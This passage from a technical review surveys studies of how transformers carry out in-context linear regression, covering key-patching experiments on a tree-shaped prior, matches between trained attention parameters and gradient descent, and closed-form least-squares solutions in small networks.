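
A hidden quantity can also influence which information the network collects next. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, tested this in transformers that can gather only a few numbers from the context. In their theory, each number has the form

(1/N) Σⱼ yⱼ(k·xⱼ) = k·(Xᵀy)/N,

where N is the number of examples and k is a direction. Each number is therefore a measurement of the moment vector along one direction, and the network never has to collect the whole vector. In the long contexts they consider, Xᵀy/N is close to the true weights plus a little noise.

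In the main model, a feed-forward network in each layer uses a summary of the numbers collected so far to choose a direction k, which serves as the attention key. The benefit of choosing k layer by layer depends on the prior over the weights. If that prior is normal, the remaining uncertainty depends on which directions the network has measured but not on the results, so the network could do equally well by choosing all the directions in advance.

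Raj and Reddy therefore designed a tree-shaped prior in which earlier results do matter. The smallest useful tree has three weights. The first is ±0.82. If it is positive, the second is ±0.58 and the third is zero. If it is negative, the second is zero and the third is ±0.58. A network allowed two measurements should measure the first weight, then use its sign to decide which of the others to measure. A network that has to choose both measurements in advance can use the second to measure the other two weights together, but this lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √2.

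The experiments used a tree with eight levels and 255 weights, of which only eight are non-zero in any context. Raj and Reddy compared three networks that could each collect M numbers in total.

| Network | Normal prior | Tree prior |
|---|---|---|
| M layers, one number per layer, with feed-forward networks | Same loss as the others | Lower loss than near-optimal fixed measurements |
| One layer, M numbers, with feed-forward networks | Same loss as the others | Matches near-optimal fixed measurements |
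| One layer, M numbers, no feed-forward networks | Same loss as the others | Matches the best linear estimator limited to M directions |

These results agree with the theory, although the deep network did worse than a simple step-by-step search through the tree. Longer contexts and larger feed-forward networks did not close the gap.

To test the mechanism directly, they recorded the keys at every layer of an eight-layer network as it ran on a donor context. They then ran the network on a target context whose weights came from another branch of the tree, replacing the target's keys with the donor's from a chosen layer onwards. The loss rose sharply when the two branches separated near the root and the replacement began in an early layer. It hardly changed when the branches separated late or the replacement began in a late layer. The controls were a run with no replacement and donor contexts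 with the same weights as the target.

This is stronger evidence than a probe because the damage varies by layer and branch as the theory predicts. In this architecture, context information can reach the keys only through the summary, so the experiment shows that the summary affects what later layers measure.

A more exact test would compare the size of the damage with the amount of information lost. The loss can be scaled so that always predicting zero gives a loss of 1. On that scale, replacing all the keys in an ideal search without noise would give a loss of about 0.50 if the two branches separate at the first fork, and about 0.03 if they separate at the fifth. Much larger losses would suggest that the foreign keys also put the network into states it never encountered in training.

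Raj and Reddy found a similar pattern in a conventional linear-attention transformer, using the same inputs for the donor and the target. This result is weaker evidence for steering because a conventional key can depend directly on an example's label as well as on a summary of the context, so patching the early keys can also transfer the donor's labels. They also found the advantage of depth with softmax attention, but their patching results cover only linear attention.

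### Reading the parameters

A network's parameters specify its whole calculation, including any quantity that a probe might miss, but researchers can interpret them fully only in very simple networks. The clearest example is a single layer of linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues matched its trained parameters to their hand-built gradient step after correcting for scale. They could make this correction because the layer's output depends on only two matrix products, one from the keys and queries and the other from the values and output projection, and multiplying one product by a constant while dividing the other by it leaves the output unchanged.

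The match implies that no position in the trained network holds the weight vector, so a probe for the weights should fail even though the network performs a known gradient step.

von Oswald and colleagues also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although they had trained it to run only once. After they reduced the step size of both methods by the same factor, its loss fell exactly as that of gradient descent did. This supports the view that the layer had learned an update rule that it could reuse.

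That layer received each input and its label together at one position. In most experiments they are at separate positions, so the network first has to combine them. von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on prompts with separate positions. Shortly before its accuracy reached that of one gradient step, the first layer's output at each position became sensitive to the next position but stayed independent of the others. They interpret this as the first layer copying and the second layer taking a gradient step. The network matched one step of gradient descent, not two, which fits this account.

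The copying result is less direct than the match between parameters, and the researchers call it preliminary. They could not train this network without softmax in its first layer.

### A closed-form solution in small networks

Gradient descent needs only multiplication and addition, but the textbook formula for fitting a straight line also needs division. The least-squares prediction at u is

ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄),

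where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and labels, V is the variance of the inputs, and C is their covariance with the labels. Two papers from July and November 2026 look for the division by V in two-layer networks with a hidden size of four. In the hand-built version, layer normalisation performs it. Both papers train the networks on least-squares predictions and penalise the absolute values of some parameters, which pushes the unnecessary ones towards zero.

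For *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, Hagiwara (2026) trained ten networks. The correlation between the divisor in layer normalisation and V was above 0.9 in two of them, but only 0.51 in the most accurate network. Hagiwara concludes that there is probably another way to solve the problem.

He examined one of the two closely matching networks in more detail and found that a single hidden coordinate at the query position dominated the network's output. When he set all the other output parameters to zero, the predictions stayed close to least squares but became less accurate. That coordinate therefore takes part in the computation, but the rest of the network also contributes.

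The November paper adds a mask that keeps the query out of the averages over the context. Hagiwara again analysed one of the two closely matching networks, separating its output into contributions from different positions. The query position supplied the slope, while the 50 context positions added a term that did not depend on the query.

Both contributions also contained terms that are not in the formula, but these cancelled. For example, the coefficient of ȳ/V was 0.722 at the query position and −0.720 at the context positions. In the hand-built network, the query position supplies the whole prediction and these terms do not appear. Hagiwara attributes the difference to the many ways linear attention can produce the same output.

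The total output fitted the formula's terms with an R² of 0.99997, but the output of any network that closely matches least squares would fit them well. The tracking of V is more specific evidence, but it is still a correlation. A researcher could test for causation by replacing the divisor with one from a context whose inputs have twice the variance. If layer normalisation performs the division, as it does in the hand-built network, the slope should halve and the ȳ term should stay the same.

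Accuracy does not distinguish this solution from gradient descent either. Four gradient steps with a well-chosen learning rate had an average error of 0.000061, compared with 0.000058 for the network. Hagiwara argues that two layers are too few to perform enough gradient steps, and suggests that gradient descent may become effective in larger networks. The results are limited to one input variable and to training on least-squares answers instead of the labels.

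### Weight estimates as outputs

In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, a single layer of linear attention adds each new weight estimate to the end of the prompt, then uses it to calculate the next. In the paper's construction, the attention score for example j is the prediction error xⱼ·w − yⱼ, where w is the latest estimate. The layer multiplies this error by −ηxⱼ and averages over the examples, which gives exactly one gradient step.

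Without intermediate estimates, the best such layer can only output the best linear prediction of the weights from the moment vector. With 20 examples in ten dimensions, this prediction leaves on average 35% of the squared length of the true weights unexplained. With intermediate estimates, the error can be made very small in a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the number of dimensions, provided there are somewhat more examples than dimensions. The paper also proves that training can reach this solution from a specially chosen starting point, with one parameter fixed throughout.

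Each estimate is an input to the next step, so a researcher can edit it without a probe. In the running example, gradient descent moves from (1, 0.75) to (1.3125, 1.0625). If a researcher replaced (1.3125, 1.0625) with (0, 0), the next step of gradient descent would return to (1, 0.75). The heavy-ball method would generally give a different estimate, because its next step also depends on the estimate before the replaced one.

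However, this network's training data include the successive estimates from gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, so the network learns to imitate an algorithm the researchers had already chosen.
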